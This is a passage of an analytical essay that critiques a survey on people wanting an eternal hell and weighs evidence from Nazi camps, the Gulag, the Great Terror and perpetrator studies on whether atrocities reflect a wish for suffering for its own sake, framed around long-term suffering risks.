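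The researchers treat this drop partly as a sign of inconsistency, but someone can consistently want Hitler and a few thousand others to burn forever without wanting it for 80 million people. The combined rule is too strict in this respect, because it excludes anyone who would condemn half a percent of humanity (about 40 million people) or who thinks that "Millions of years" would be enough.

The rule doesn't exclude people who want hell as a deterrent, a possibility the researchers mention. Someone who wants hell to exist to deter murderers could meet all three conditions, even though they might prefer hell to be only a rumour if the rumour worked just as well.

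### The dispute over data quality

The combined rule was applied in addition to quality checks that removed 65% of the participants. To stay in, people had to pass two attention checks and the arithmetic test, give a plausible age, and say that they had answered with complete honesty. In Pakistan, only 13% passed these checks. If each country supplied about 500 people, that would leave around 65 Pakistanis, and 10.5% of them would be about seven people. With a sample this small, the true rate among similar people could easily be 5% or 20%.

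Excluding this many people is defensible, because inattentive answers are worse than no answers. But the remaining participants may not be typical even of those who signed up. Althaus, Harris and colleagues also tried stricter checks, which left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less retributive.

After publication, an online reader noticed that in the supplementary tables, a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. Three other countries had similar figures. The reader suspected that the researchers had mixed up their results or that many participants had answered at random. One of the researchers replied that readers should ignore the table because it covered 2,980 participants, almost all of them included regardless of quality. In the filtered sample, the corresponding figure for China was 10%.

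The reader's second guess was a good one. If 60% of the Chinese participants had moved the slider at random and the rest had chosen low numbers, about 25% of the whole Chinese sample would have landed at 58% or higher. Another participant in the discussion added that if the Chinese sample contained so many more careless people before filtering, more of them had probably slipped through the filter.

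The researchers answered that they had designed the combined rule so that random answers would rarely meet it, and that the share of participants who met it stayed about the same when they included people who had failed the attention checks. This doesn't rule out careless answers. If the people who failed had mostly clicked at random, only about 4% of them would have met the rule, and including them should have lowered the share a lot. Since it didn't, many of them must have answered in some other way. They may have been sincere people who failed a check, or they may have agreed with everything and picked the last option, in which case the rule would have counted them by mistake.

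Response times might help distinguish these groups, since nobody can read and consider a question about eternal torture in one second. But the researchers didn't record how long people spent on each question. They also chose not to model carelessness statistically, because they thought this would require assumptions they didn't believe.

The differences between countries are the least reliable part of the results. One of the researchers has suggested that, if the figures hold up, they would count against a future dominated by China. But the main British and American samples came from one recruitment website, Prolific, and the samples from the other four countries came from another, Positly. On Prolific, 39% of the American participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the Americans on Positly, which is much closer to the share in representative surveys. So some of the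 difference between the American and Chinese results may be due to the use of different websites.

Professional translators worked on the questions, but people in different places may still understand a statement differently. *The Shorter Dark Tetrad for Muslim Societies* describes a test of the Short Dark Tetrad on 370 young adults in the Punjab. Their answers fell clearly into the test's four groups of statements only after the researchers dropped one statement from each group, including one from the sadism scale. Interpretations of "evil", "deserve" and "hell" probably vary even more than interpretations of ordinary personality questions.

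### Answers that cost nothing

Even a careful, representative survey would have another problem, because respondents don't have to give up anything or live with the result. Althaus, Harris and colleagues admit that some participants may have read the question about hell as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered "very boo!" People who answer this way are expressing disapproval without having formed a view about how the universe should be.

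Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which he makes Hitler suffer appallingly, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on it. On a bad day he might agree that Hitler deserves unbearable pain forever, but that would not show that he wants to create hell. Nobody knows how many of the participants would likewise endorse such a punishment without wanting to carry it out.

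The researchers reply that sufficiently powerful AI might make acting on a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. If a ruler only had to say yes, thoughtless answers could be dangerous. This is a fair point about rulers who act on impulse, but it doesn't show how many people would still say yes the next day. The suffering would be eternal only if neither they nor their successors ever changed their minds.

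### Believing in hell and wanting to create one

Far more Americans believe in hell than think we should create it if it didn't exist. Christianity Today's *Heaven and Hell* (2021) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 6,485 American adults, in which 62% believed in hell and 53% thought people suffer there psychologically and physically. In Althaus and Harris's survey, 18–20% of the British and American participants on Prolific agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, and fewer met the combined rule. The samples aren't comparable, especially since Prolific has so many atheists, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by sampling alone.

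People can believe in hell without wanting humans to create one. A woman who believes in hell may be terrified that her son will end up there. If she learned that it didn't exist, she'd be relieved, and she wouldn't want anybody to build it. Many believers would also think it blasphemous for humans to try, because Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. Althaus, Harris and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has called for a man-made hell, but they worry that a fanatic might misread his religion or use it as an excuse for cruelty.

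Doctrine also makes the slider harder to interpret. Two hadiths (reports of Muhammad's words) in one of the most authoritative Sunni collections give the ratio of people bound for hell to people bound for paradise as 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. A Muslim participant who said that most of humanity deserves eternal pain might have been reporting what he had learned without being pleased about it. Other believers expect far fewer people to be damned. Some Christians hold that God will eventually save everyone, and others that he destroys the damned instead of tormenting them. In the Pew survey, 68% of Catholics but only 34% of Protestants took the more generous view of what happens to nonbelievers.

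People can also want a hell without believing in one. China had some of the higher rates in Althaus and Harris's survey, although most of the Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics, and 11–14% of the mostly non-religious British sample met the combined rule on the hell statement. Atheists may have more reason than believers to want a man-made hell, since they don't expect God to punish anyone. If these answers are sincere, a decline in religion wouldn't eliminate the desire for a hell.

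Belief in hell seems to go with harsher views about ordinary criminals. In *Hell to Pay* (2016), Baker and Booth analysed a national sample of Americans and found that people who believed in the existence and power of Satan and hell were much more punitive, both in general and about the death penalty. But people who attended services, prayed and read scripture more often were less punitive. Fundamentalism, literal belief in scripture and ideas about what God is like made no difference once the analysis accounted for beliefs about evil.

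So religious people differ in how punitive they are. Someone who rarely goes to church but is sure that Satan is at work in the world will tend to be more punitive than a devout churchgoer who doubts it. Baker and Booth's results are correlations, however. Believing in hell may make people punitive, or punitive people may find hell easier to believe in. Supporting the death penalty is also very different from wanting anyone to suffer forever, since an execution ends the prisoner's suffering.

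### What a better survey would ask

The easiest improvements are technical. Researchers could use the same method to recruit representative samples in every country, record how long people take to answer each question, and include some statements with the opposite meaning, such as "Nobody should suffer forever, whatever they have done." People who agree with that statement but also say they want to create hell are either not paying attention or haven't decided what they think.

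Surveys would be more informative if they separated the wish for suffering from the wish to deter. Participants could choose between a world where everyone believes in hell but it's empty, and one where hell is full but nobody outside knows it exists. Someone who wants to deter murderers should choose the first, and only someone who wants the suffering itself has much reason to choose the second. Other questions could offer painless death or sincere remorse as alternatives to pain. The questions should describe specific wrongdoers and their crimes, because people can agree to punish "evil people" while imagining different ones.

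Researchers could also ask participants how much they would give up to run a hell, after telling them that it would use resources that could otherwise cure diseases or make their own families richer. The amounts would be hypothetical, but they would still help to distinguish someone who would lose interest if hell cost 1% of their country's income from someone who would pay half. Varying the number of people condemned would also help to show whether participants want more suffering after the worst offenders have been punished, which we can't learn from the existing survey.

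Researchers could then follow up with the people who gave the most extreme answers. *What is malevolence?* calls for more interviews about how people understand such statements and what motivates them. A reader of the hell survey proposed having an AI chatbot talk to the participants who had consistently endorsed eternal punishment and gently argue for less suffering. This would test how firmly they held their views. A fair version would include arguments on both sides, since people may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. The worrying participants would be those who still chose the full, secret hell a month later, after thinking hard about what even one day there would be like.

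## The record of the concentration camps and the Gulag

The men who ran the Nazi camps and the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, had millions of people in their power, unlike a survey respondent who wants evil people to suffer forever. Althaus names both systems as examples of what a wish for others' suffering might lead to. But guards also hurt prisoners to frighten them or make them work, and many prisoners suffered from hunger and disease that nobody bothered to prevent. The camps support Althaus's argument only insofar as somebody wanted the suffering when it served no other purpose.

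### How the Nazi camps changed

The Nazis opened Dachau in March 1933 to lock up communists and other political opponents. Guards beat and humiliated prisoners there from early on, but most of the first prisoners went home within months. Abusing and then releasing prisoners made sense as a way to terrorise the public, because a man who came back from Dachau frightened his neighbours even if he said nothing about it. In November 1938, the police sent about 26,000 Jewish men to the camps and soon released most of them, often on condition that they left Germany.

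Forced labour became much more important during the war. In 1942, the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, put them under its business department. The number of prisoners rose from about 21,000 in August 1939 to more than 700,000 in January 1945. At first, so many prisoners died that the deaths interfered with the work. In December 1942, SS administrators complained to camp doctors that about 70,000 of 136,000 recent arrivals were already dead. By the SS's figures, the monthly death rate then fell from about 10% to about 2% by the following August. The administrators wanted prisoners to live longer because they needed workers, though a sadist might also want prisoners to live longer. At Auschwitz, SS doctors kept sending Jewish prisoners to be killed once they were too weak to work.

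The extermination camps at Chełmno, Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka, all in occupied Poland, existed almost entirely to kill Jews, and most people died within hours of arriving. Auschwitz and Majdanek each served as both a concentration camp and a killing centre. In *KL* (2015), a history of the concentration camps, Nikolaus Wachsmann estimates that 2.3 million people entered them and more than 1.7 million died, nearly a million of them Jews at Auschwitz. His figures exclude the four extermination camps, where more than 1.5 million others died.

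The extermination camps were a greater crime than Dachau, but they aren't better evidence that the Nazis wanted suffering for its own sake. At Treblinka, the SS disguised the arrival area as a railway station to keep people calm, but also used whips to hurry them along. Both methods made the killing faster, although one reduced the victims' fear and the other increased it. We'd expect this from people who mainly wanted the Jews dead, like Aristotle's hater, who doesn't mind whether his victims feel anything.

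The Nazis killed Jews even when their labor was useful. In November 1943, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish workers in the Lublin district in two days, although many of them were producing goods for the German war effort. This would have been odd if the Nazis had killed Jews only to help win the war. But the SS feared revolts after recent uprisings at Treblinka and Sobibór, and Nazi leaders believed more generally that Jews were a deadly threat to Germany. MacAskill could therefore say that the Nazis killed to protect themselves from an imaginary threat. That wouldn't be very reassuring about the future, because people acting on a delusion can keep pursuing a goal after every practical reason for it is gone.

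### Useless violence

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, concluded that the Nazis wanted their enemies not only to die but to die in torment. A chapter of his book *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) describes "useless violence", his term for violence whose only aim was pain, or which went far beyond any practical aim it had. New prisoners got soup but no spoon, so they had to lap it up like dogs or buy a spoon with bread. After the SS left, the survivors found thousands of spoons in the camp's stores. Levi also describes two dying women in their nineties whom the Germans took from an infirmary in Italy and put on the train to Auschwitz, although it would have been easier to let them die in bed.

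The deportation of the old women is weaker evidence of a desire to inflict suffering than it seems, because an official ordered to deport every Jew would have deported them whatever he felt about their pain. Withholding spoons from prisoners is stronger evidence, because handing them out would have cost almost nothing and keeping them back didn't produce more work or speed up the killing. Those in charge may never have thought about spoons, but Levi saw a deliberate intention to humiliate, and the camp had many similar rules.

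Franz Stangl, who commanded Sobibór and then Treblinka, gave a different explanation. The journalist Gitta Sereny interviewed him in prison in 1971 for her book *Into That Darkness* (1974). She asked him what the point of the humiliation and cruelty had been if the SS were going to kill everyone anyway. He replied that it was to condition the men who had to do the killing, so that they could do it. A guard who has seen people naked, filthy and terrified may find it easier to think of them as less than human. Stangl said that he himself had come to see the victims as cargo.

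Levi quotes this answer at the end of his chapter. He finds it monstrous but not illogical, and accepts it as the one use of useless violence. The two men's views are therefore largely compatible. Levi shows that much of the cruelty went beyond what the work of the camps required, and Stangl suggests that it still served a purpose through its effect on the guards.

Stangl isn't a reliable witness. He was appealing a life sentence, and his answer makes the cruelty sound like a way to manage the guards. His answer also explains only part of the record. Guards at Dachau were humiliating prisoners in 1933, when they expected to release most of them and had no mass killing to prepare for. The aim could have been to terrorize prisoners, but that would mean humiliation served different purposes at different times. Even if Stangl's superiors encouraged cruelty to harden the guards, some guards may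 have enjoyed it.

Wolfgang Sofsky, a German sociologist, offered a third explanation in *The Order of Terror* (1993). He argued that guards in the concentration camps had absolute power and used violence to show that they could do anything at all. An ordinary tyrant hurts people to make them obey and can stop when they do, but in Sofsky's account obedience didn't protect anyone in the camps. He thought that even work often served mainly to torment and destroy the prisoners, as when guards made them carry stones from one place to another and back.

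Sofsky's account fits the pointless work well, but if absolute power had no purpose beyond itself, it's hard to see why the SS released so many prisoners in the 1930s or tried to reduce deaths when it needed workers. Sofsky may be right about what guards did when no one above them cared, while their superiors still had goals that limited or redirected the violence. His account also doesn't require the guards to want suffering, since they may have wanted to feel powerful. Foulkes found the same difficulty in telling these motives apart in research on sadism.

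These explanations have different implications for a future with better technology. If Stangl was right, a machine that killed people without human guards would make the humiliation pointless, because there would be no guards to condition. Sofsky's guards would lose the chance to show their power in person, though a ruler might enjoy having such power from a distance. Better machines would give the Nazis more of what they wanted only if, as Levi believed, they wanted their enemies to die in torment.

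### Labour and hunger in the Gulag

According to the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library's research guide *Soviet Gulag*, the Gulag had at least 476 camp complexes at its height, and about 18 million people went through the camps between 1929 and 1953. The state used the camps to repress its opponents and to get slave labour. Prisoners felled timber, mined gold and coal, and built canals and railways, often in places where few free workers would go. *Golfo Alexopoulos. Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag*, a book review by Mikhail Nakonechnyi (2020), describes the Gulag as a gigantic system for exploiting forced labour.

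Camp managers usually fed prisoners according to how much they produced. The managers meant this as an incentive, but it could kill people who were already weak. In a hypothetical example, a prisoner who meets his quota burns 3,500 calories a day and gets 3,000, while a sick prisoner who does half as much work burns 3,000 and gets 1,800. Both men are starving, but the sick one is short by 1,200 calories a day instead of 500. He gets weaker, produces less and receives even less food.

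Prisoners can suffer and die in a labor camp even if nobody wants them to suffer. If the police can deliver a new prisoner for less than it costs to nurse a sick one, a manager who cares only about output will let the sick one die, and the planners in Moscow didn't have to watch. The owner of the AI company in Althaus's trade would be making a similar choice if she picked the cheaper training method, except that the Soviet managers knew for certain that their workers could suffer.

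Surviving letters suggest that some officials thought of deaths mainly as a statistical problem. Camps could release prisoners with incurable illnesses, and those who died at home did not count as camp deaths. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes a legal official at one camp who complained in 1935 that prisoners often died waiting for these releases, which raised the camp's mortality rate. In April 1943, the head of the Gulag forbade camps to include the deaths of released prisoners in their figures. In 1945, a regional health director told her boss that mortality was high because the camps had almost stopped releasing incurably ill prisoners.

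The officials' behaviour fits indifference much better than sadism or compassion. A sadist wouldn't have much reason to send a dying man home, and someone who cared about the man would have tried to help him before he was dying.

### How many people died

The releases are also the main reason why historians disagree about the number of deaths. The estimates cover different groups of people, so they aren't directly comparable:

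| Estimate | Who it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Archival records | Prisoners in camps and colonies, about 1930–53 | 1.5–1.7 million |
| Applebaum (2003) | Recorded deaths in camps, colonies and exile settlements | About 2.7 million |
| Alexopoulos (2017) | Prisoners, including many who died after release | At least 6 million |

If 18 million people went through the camps and colonies, about 9% died according to the archival figure, and a third died according to Alexopoulos's. The University of Hawaii's guide gives a wider range, from three million to 20 million deaths.

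In *Gulag: A History*, Anne Applebaum treats her death total as incomplete because the records omit many deaths, such as those during transport. She also counts about six million people whom the state exiled to remote settlements. In a 2015 biography of Stalin, the Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk estimates that courts and other bodies passed about 20 million sentences of imprisonment between 1930 and 1952. Some people received more than one sentence, so his estimate is compatible with a total of 18 million prisoners.

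The Gulag freed 5.4 million people between 1934 and 1952, including about 620,000 in 1941, the year Germany invaded. This archival finding surprised many historians (Ellman 2002). The releases suggest that the Gulag was not a system for killing everyone who entered it, but some of the people it freed were dying. Nakonechnyi considers the release of prisoners on medical grounds the most important reason why the registered number of deaths is too low. He also found that officials in one part of Siberia had registered thousands of people as runaways who had actually died of starvation and exposure.

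Golfo Alexopoulos went further in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag*, arguing that the Gulag deliberately worked prisoners until they were useless, then hid their deaths by releasing them before they died. She also argued that the last years of Stalin's life were the deadliest. A 2018 review in *Slavic Review* disputes much of this. The reviewer thinks she misread a key category, "directed to other places of detention", as release from the Gulag, when these prisoners had probably just moved to other camps. She also gives no detailed breakdown of her estimate of six million deaths. No new documents prove that Stalin deliberately organised mass death by starvation in the camps, so whether he intended it remains a matter of interpretation.

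The Gulag's official death rates rose and fell with the Soviet Union's food supply, which supports the view that most prisoners died of exploitation and neglect. About a quarter of the prisoners died in 1942, when much of the country was short of food, and fewer than one in a hundred died each year in the early 1950s. Hidden deaths could make the later figure far too low, but they wouldn't explain the wartime peak. Someone who wanted prisoners to suffer as much as possible would have had no reason to feed them better after the war.

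If Alexopoulos is right about the number of deaths, the Gulag was much deadlier than the archives suggest. The higher death toll would still be weak evidence that anyone valued suffering for its own sake, because a manager who works prisoners to death is using them for another purpose.

In March 1953, within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They had come to think of the camps as wasteful. MacAskill would expect roughly this if the suffering was a means to an end. But nobody had managed to arrange such a release while Stalin was alive, so the economic argument may not have been enough to persuade him.

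### Class enemies and the Great Terror

The Soviet state killed people deliberately as well as through neglect. It shot about 680,000 people during the Great Terror of 1937–38, according to its own records. Estimates made before the archives opened varied widely. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts* mentions one American scholar who put the deaths in the Great Purge at only 75,000 to 200,000. The historian R. W. Davies thought the archives proved this scholar's figures far too low and the best-known high estimates for the 1930s far too high. He put the decade's total at 10–11 million deaths, which must include millions from famine.

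In July 1937, the Soviet secret police sent each region quotas for how many people to shoot and how many to send to the camps. The quotas covered "former kulaks" (peasants whom the state considered rich), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". A man could count as an enemy because of his family or his old job, even if he had done nothing. The state could shoot or imprison him because it thought people like him were dangerous, without believing that he deserved to suffer.

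Stalin's government also authorised torture. In a telegram of January 1939, Stalin told officials that the party leadership had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937, and defended it as a way to expose enemies faster. Interrogators used it on a huge scale to get confessions to imaginary plots. These false confessions gave the police more names, helped them meet their quotas and seemed to prove that the plots were real. Like the guard who wants to know who dug the tunnel, an interrogator could stop once he had what he needed, though many prisoners were then shot.

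The language of the period was also sometimes vengeful. In 1918, after the murder of one Bolshevik leader and an attempt on Lenin's life, a Bolshevik newspaper demanded "more blood, as much as possible" from the middle classes. This kind of wish should worry Althaus because it has no upper limit. Stalin's 1937 toast to the complete destruction of all enemies and their families was just as ruthless, but it had a limit, since killing them all would have fulfilled it.

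### Counting the worst atrocities since 1800

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues list 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people each, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 181 million, or 68%. They consider ideological fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and the deaths under King Leopold's rule over the Congo mainly to greed.

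They also report that fanatical actors caused 69% of all deaths and non-fanatical ones 16%. These percentages use a smaller denominator, the 253 million deaths in events that each killed more than 500,000 people, so 69% means 174 million and 16% means 40 million. The remaining 39 million presumably belong to cases that they couldn't assign clearly to either group. Even if none of the deaths in the smaller events involved fanatics, the fanatical share would still be 174 out of 266 million, or 65%.

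Leaving out accidental famines could matter more. The researchers exclude famines in British India that killed around 25–30 million people, as well as about 30 million deaths from Mao's Great Leap Forward, because they don't think anyone intended those deaths. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. We can put the excluded famines back in, taking 27.5 million for India:

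| Famines added | Total deaths | Fanatical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 253 million | 69% |
| Great Leap Forward, as fanatical | 283 million | 72% |
| The same, plus British India as non-fanatical | 310.5 million | 66% |
| Both, as non-fanatical | 310.5 million | 56% |

Fanatics remain responsible for most of the deaths in every row. But the researchers don't count deaths the same way for every event. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another Chinese civil war) and the Congo, they include deaths from disease and hunger, because the records are too poor to separate these from violent deaths. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

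The classification is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. Reclassifying about 48 million deaths would bring the fanatical share below half, and a common estimate for the Second World War alone is 66 million. The researchers count an event as fanatical when fanaticism was among its most important causes, while accepting that power struggles, economic crises and old grievances also contributed. Another researcher could describe the Second World War as a struggle for territory between states, one of which had a fanatical leader.

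"Fanaticism" is also a loose term. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist brought up the massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with Western support. One of the researchers replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove the killing, and that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. Another reader objected that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. If an ideology counts as fanatical whenever its followers commit mass murder, then the claim that fanatics commit most mass murders follows from the definition. The researchers' argument is stronger when it relies on beliefs people held before they gained power, such as those Hitler set out in *Mein Kampf* years before he ruled Germany.

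The researchers also respond to the objection that it's circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. They point out that people can kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, so the selection didn't guarantee the result. This seems right. But killing intentionally isn't the same as wanting suffering for its own sake. A soldier who shoots a sentry kills him intentionally and may wish he didn't have to. The researchers sometimes move too quickly from one to the other when they argue that intentional deaths reveal what people ultimately want.

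Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering, as the researchers acknowledge. They give the example of North Korea, where the regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of the 26 million inhabitants live in misery. They think torture is probably the kind of harm most relevant to s-risks, but they use deaths because deaths are much easier to count.

### Conquest and unequal power

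A reader of the essay argued that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. He pointed out that the Mongols didn't think their enemies were evil. They wanted an empire and fought very effectively. European colonisers had far better weapons than the people whose land they took, and he thought they would have taken it for material reasons even without racist beliefs. He thought atrocities mostly happen because some people are much more powerful than others, but he blamed the Great Purge on ideology because it was so useless and self-destructive.

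Starting the count in 1800 leaves out the Mongols and most of the colonisation of the Americas. A spreadsheet by Luke Muehlhauser, based on death tolls collected by the writer Matthew White, puts Chinggis Khan's wars at 37.5 million deaths, or about 9.5% of the world's population. The Second World War killed about 2.9%. Such old figures are very uncertain and may well be too high. One reason, according to *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology*, an essay about compilations of this kind, is that reported deaths can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so exaggerations don't cancel out.

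The researchers reply that Chinggis Khan may have had partly religious motives, since he came to believe that heaven had chosen him to rule. The reader considers this weak, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The researchers also argue that very unequal power can prevent wars, because the weaker side gives in. They cite the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant and wars between states were rare. They think that what the powerful want matters most.

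Unequal power may well make wars shorter, but it can't be a safeguard against camps, since a prisoner in Auschwitz or Siberia was about as powerless as a person can be. Great cruelty does seem to usually require such an imbalance, but the imbalance doesn't seem to explain why the SS killed Jewish workers it could have kept using. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) builds a model that starts from the wish to acquire territory and adds hostility between groups. In data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion has a stronger association than ethnicity.

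The researchers' best reply about s-risks is that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever, because he wants land and obedience and might accept a deal that gave him both. That is a good reason to worry more about fanatics than about conquerors, but it doesn't come from the count of atrocities. Chinggis Khan would be near the top of a longer list of killers, and he might still be a much smaller danger to the far future than a less powerful man who wanted his enemies to suffer forever.

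### Killing victims or keeping them alive

Someone who wants suffering on an astronomical scale has to keep victims alive or create new ones. Neither Hitler's government nor Stalin's made a policy of this. The Nazis were quickest to kill the people they hated most. The Soviet state shot many of its supposed enemies, and released others or let them die once they were no longer useful.

If the leaders had cared a lot about prolonging suffering, we'd expect to find orders to keep some prisoners alive only to make them suffer. The surviving orders are overwhelmingly about security, labour and killing. Cost may have kept the leaders from doing more to prolong suffering, since prisoners need food and guards, and a government at war has other uses for both. But even a poor government could have afforded one small prison for this purpose, holding only its worst enemies.

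The written record probably makes cruelty look more practical than it was. An official who wants more guards or fewer deaths has to justify the request to his superiors, and he will write about output even if he likes watching prisoners suffer. Survivors' memoirs may err in the other direction, because neglect can look like malice to a hungry prisoner. Levi could see that prisoners had no spoons, but not why. We can therefore learn a good deal from the archives about what the camps were for, but much less about how many people in them would have kept hurting prisoners with nothing to gain from it.

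Orders that serve no worldly purpose are better evidence that some people value inflicting suffering. *David Althaus's Shortform* mentions reports that senior officials in Iran ordered the rape of female prisoners so that they would go to hell, or at least not to heaven. The men who carried out such orders may have used religion as an excuse. But if the officials meant what they reportedly said, they wanted the women to keep suffering after death, when their suffering could no longer produce confessions or labour, or frighten others.

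## Studies of perpetrators and rulers

Researchers have used interrogations, interviews, questionnaires and biographies to find out what individual killers, soldiers and rulers wanted, but all of these sources can mislead. Under German law, a killing counts as murder if the killer acted from bloodlust or some other "base motive", and after 1960 it was too late to prosecute manslaughter from the Nazi period. A policeman interrogated in the 1960s therefore had a strong reason to deny that he had hated his victims or enjoyed killing them. A former rebel talking to a psychologist has less to fear from telling the truth, but he may boast. Dictators don't take personality tests, so biographers depend on people who knew them and often held grudges against them.

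### The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101

In July 1942, a German police battalion of nearly 500 men was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. Their commander, Major Trapp, wept as he told them, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Most stayed and shot. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), a chapter reprinted from the historian's 1992 book, estimates that 80–90% of the men became killers, although almost all were horrified and disgusted at first. The host of the Psychiatry & Psychotherapy Podcast, introducing an interview with Browning, gives the battalion's toll as 38,000 Jews shot and another 45,000 deported.

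Nobody had picked these men for the job. They were mostly middle-aged, working-class conscripts from Hamburg, and few had seen combat. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, so they knew other moral standards. They could also refuse without much risk. According to Browning, no defendant in hundreds of postwar trials documented a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

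Browning thinks conformity explains much of what the men did. The battalion had to carry out the shooting whether or not a particular man took part, so a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked seeming to criticize them. Most of those who refused therefore said they were too weak to kill, not that it was wrong.

The men's behaviour when nobody was watching is probably the best evidence of what they wanted. Many disobeyed orders to shoot infants and people in hiding when no keen colleague was there to report them. A man who wanted Jews to suffer would have had no reason to hold back. But a smaller group grew increasingly enthusiastic and volunteered for firing squads. Browning describes one officer, Lieutenant Gnade, as a sadist who took pleasure in his work. Gnade had once rushed his men out of Minsk so they wouldn't have to take part in killings there, so his sadism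 seems to have developed later.

Browning's evidence comes from what around 125 of the men told prosecutors more than 20 years after the war, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Ordinary Men*. He finds their talk of peer pressure credible because obedience to orders would have been a better excuse. That's a fair point, but admitting to peer pressure was still much safer than admitting to hatred.

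He also compares the battalion with Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which about a third of the 11 student guards became cruel, a middle group followed the rules, and two treated the prisoners kindly. The resemblance is now less striking because in 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported, based on the experiment's archives, that Zimbardo's team had coached the guards to be tough.

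Browning thinks almost any group of men could produce enough killers, but he points out that some individuals refused and others stopped. Some people go further and conclude from cases like this that anyone would have done the same. Henderson writes in *Unmasking Malevolence*, an essay on the psychology of evil, that you or I would in all likelihood have supported such a regime if we had lived under it.

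### Goldhagen's reading of the same men

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied many of the same interrogations, but argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that most of the killers didn't need pressure from their comrades. In his view, they thought it was right to kill Jews because they had grown up in a culture that saw Jews as a deadly evil. He pointed to men who humiliated Jews before shooting them, which no one had ordered, and to others who took souvenir photographs.

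Goldhagen distrusted anything the men said in their own defence unless other evidence confirmed it. This protected him from their lies, but it also excluded truthful accounts of reluctance that were uncorroborated. If 50 men truthfully said they had felt sick and another 50 falsely said the same, his rule would discard nearly all 100 statements but keep the evidence of cruel acts.

Browning's best reply is that some of the killers weren't German. The battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who as far as anyone can tell behaved much like the rest. At several massacres, the Germans also brought in auxiliaries from eastern Europe to do the shooting. So a specifically German hatred can't have been necessary for someone to take part. But many of the Germans may still have hated Jews, as plenty of other Europeans did.

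If Browning is right, most of the killers had no lasting wish to harm anyone and could go back to ordinary life after the war without giving up anything they valued. The men Goldhagen describes would be more worrying in the long run, because they would keep wanting the killing until they changed their minds about the victims. But neither Browning nor Goldhagen thinks that most of the battalion was sadistic. Goldhagen's killers resemble the fanatic who thinks everyone outside his movement is a wrongdoer, and most of them cared more about getting rid of Jews than about making them suffer.

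### How many perpetrators enjoy it

The psychologist Roy Baumeister tried to estimate how many perpetrators are like Gnade. According to a summary from NCJRS, a US government criminal justice library, his book *Evil* (1997) names four root causes of evil: material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and the pursuit of sadistic pleasure. He considered sadistic pleasure the rarest, and thought that only about 5 or 6% of perpetrators enjoy hurting people.

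Baumeister's estimate implies that about 25 men in a battalion of 500 would enjoy inflicting harm. But he had no representative sample of perpetrators. He relied mainly on research on violent offenders, in which the researchers decided who counted as sadistic. Convicted criminals may differ a lot from conscripts, and both have reasons to hide any pleasure they felt. The estimate is best read as an informed guess that enjoyment is unusual but not extremely rare.

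Interviews with former fighters give much higher numbers. Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and their colleagues at the University of Konstanz study what they call appetitive aggression, meaning violence that people find exciting or pleasurable in itself. They measure it with 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 60. One question is whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer.

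Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 people leaving armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. They used these questions with the 95 who left during a period of heavy fighting, of whom 93% had killed someone. These men agreed with some of the statements much more often than with others:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
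| Beating a strong opponent was more pleasurable than beating a weak one | 73.7% |
| It was exciting to make an opponent really suffer | 48.4% |
| Seeing a victim's blood made fighting more enjoyable | 29.5% |
| They had harmed others just because they wanted to | 9.5% |

The first statement is about winning, since a sadist would enjoy a weak victim just as much. The second mentions suffering directly, but the opponent was usually armed and trying to kill the man answering, so the opponent's suffering also meant that the danger was passing. The last statement comes closest to describing harm for its own sake. Nine men agreed with it, but the sample is so small that the true share among similar fighters could easily be 5% or 17%. That range isn't very far from Baumeister's guess.

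The Konstanz researchers also say that people with a taste for violence may avoid the official programme through which they met these men, which would make their figures too low. But eastern Congo had suffered two decades of exceptionally cruel war, and about two thirds of the fighters had first joined an armed group as children, so soldiers elsewhere might not answer the same way.

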